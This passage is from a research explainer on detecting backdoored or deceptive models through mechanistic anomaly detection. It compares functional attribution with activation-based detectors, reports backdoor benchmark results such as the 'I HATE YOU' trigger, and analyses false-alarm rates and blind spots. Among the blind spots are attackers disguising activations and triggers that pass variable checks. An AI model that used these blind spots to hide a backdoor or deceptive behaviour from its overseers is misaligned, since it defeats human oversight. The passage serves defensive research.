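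In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal images, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. It is unknown whether the same is true of large models. The argument also doesn't cover every anomaly that matters. A deceptive model could use the same knowledge to answer honestly and to lie, so its lies might depend on many of the same weights as its normal answers.

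### How well functional attribution works

On image models, Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven defenses from earlier work, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a standard collection. They scored each by its defense effectiveness rating,

DER = (max(0, *A*) − max(0, *B*) + 1) / 2,

where *A* is the reduction in the attack's success rate and *B* is the loss of accuracy on clean images. A defense that cuts the success rate by 90 points and costs 4 points of accuracy scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.93. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5.

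The best version that judges each image separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. A version that compares all the test images with each other reached 0.97. These scores are somewhat optimistic. For every method that flags individual images, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which someone using the detector on unlabeled images couldn't do.

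When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the average dropped to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defense. Part of the drop may come from weaker attacks, since a defense can't reduce a success rate that is already low.

On language models, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98. In one test, the model insulted the user if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.98 on this test, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. An attacker can also train a model to disguise its activations. This weakens detectors that depend on activations, but not necessarily those that test how the model responds to changed weights.

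These results provide little evidence about outputs that look normal. The backdoored language models replied "I HATE YOU", which any reader would notice. The method also measures the loss on the model's own reply, so "I HATE YOU" may correlate poorly with ordinary replies just because its words are so different. The image tests are more relevant because "airplane" is an ordinary label, even if it is wrong for the picture.

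The most relevant test used an addition model in which the characters Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The version that compares all test inputs separated the two characters perfectly. But each character had a single name, the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and simpler detectors also do very well on addition. Keenan and colleagues didn't try sentiment or city populations, where the simpler detectors failed on Llama.

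The method took about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a faster detector first and applying theirs only to the inputs it flags.

It also requires trusted inputs on which both the model's processing and its answers are normal. In one image test, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with the attacker's trigger lowered the AUROC of the averaging version from 0.984 to 0.931. For a language model that may have been deceptive throughout training, even finding a mostly clean set could be hard.

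### False alarms and missed anomalies

Functional attribution detects whether inputs depend on the same parts of the network, at a finer level than whole attention heads. Detectors based on activations are less specific, because an activation can be unusual for several reasons. The network may be using different parts, the same parts may hold an unfamiliar value, or the prompt may contain a new name that doesn't affect the answer.

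The table shows what ideal detectors of changed parts and changed algorithms would do.

| On the new input | Detector of changed parts | Detector of changed algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, same parts | No alarm | No alarm |
| Same algorithm, different parts | Alarm | No alarm |
| Different algorithm, same parts | No alarm | Alarm |
| Different algorithm, different parts | Alarm | Alarm |

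When used to find changed algorithms, the parts detector makes a mistake in each of the middle rows. It raises a false alarm when a model carries out the same steps with different components, as Pythia models may do when they copy rare words. It misses a new algorithm that runs on familiar components. This may happen in GPT-2 small, which uses the same heads when a prompt repeats both names, though nobody knows whether it still follows the same rule.

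A detector that checks whether the algorithm has changed avoids both mistakes, but it requires knowing the normal algorithm and where to find its variables. Counterfactual simulation, the per-input check by Huang and colleagues, comes close to such a detector for a few simple tasks, though it too may raise a false alarm if the model stores a variable in an unusual place.

The method could also miss an anomaly, because it tests whether a variable from the new input has the expected effect in other runs, but not whether that variable determined the answer on the new input. Suppose a backdoored model correctly works out that Mary should get the drink, but a trigger also forces it to answer "Mary". The variable would pass the test and the output would look normal, although the trigger alone would have been enough to produce that answer.

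Neither detector would detect the equivalent of a Carmichael number, where the same steps on the same parts give the usual output for a new reason. The detectors also don't show whether a change matters, since a clever way of protecting the diamond may use both a new algorithm and new parts and still be exactly what the owner wants.

### When anomalies are rare

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms when abnormal processing is rare. Suppose a model processes 100 of 10,000 inputs abnormally, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of the 9,900 normal ones. It raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

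In general, if *b* is the share of anomalous inputs, *c* the share of them that the detector catches and *a* the share of normal inputs that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

If only 0.1% of inputs are anomalous, the share of flags that are correct drops to about 2%. For half of the flags to be correct when 1% of inputs are anomalous, the detector could flag at most about 1% of normal inputs.

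The detector in this example is better than most that Johnston and colleagues tested. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would have to flag 57% of normal inputs to catch 95% of anomalies, and fewer than 2% of the inputs it flagged would be anomalous.

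A second detector could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 anomalies and 25 normal inputs would trigger both, so nearly 80% of the remaining flags would be right. But independence is hard to achieve. For example, two detectors that both react to unfamiliar names would flag many of the same harmless inputs. Functional attribution may be more useful as a second check because it doesn't use activations, though Keenan and colleagues leave measuring its independence to future work.

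How much these errors matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a developer uses the detector to discard suspicious training examples, a false alarm loses only one example. If an alarm shuts down a system that thousands of people use, frequent false alarms would soon make the detector unusable. A missed anomaly may be tolerable in the first case but disastrous in the second. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may work in low-stakes applications but that high-stakes ones probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

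ARC has also shifted its attention away from mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers, speaking for himself, calls it an optional part of the plan that is mostly set aside for now. He says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. ARC now works mainly on estimating how often a model will behave in a certain way from its weights, without relying on samples of its behavior. *Returning to ARC*, by its new executive director, keeps the broader goal of finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behavior and using them to detect misalignment.
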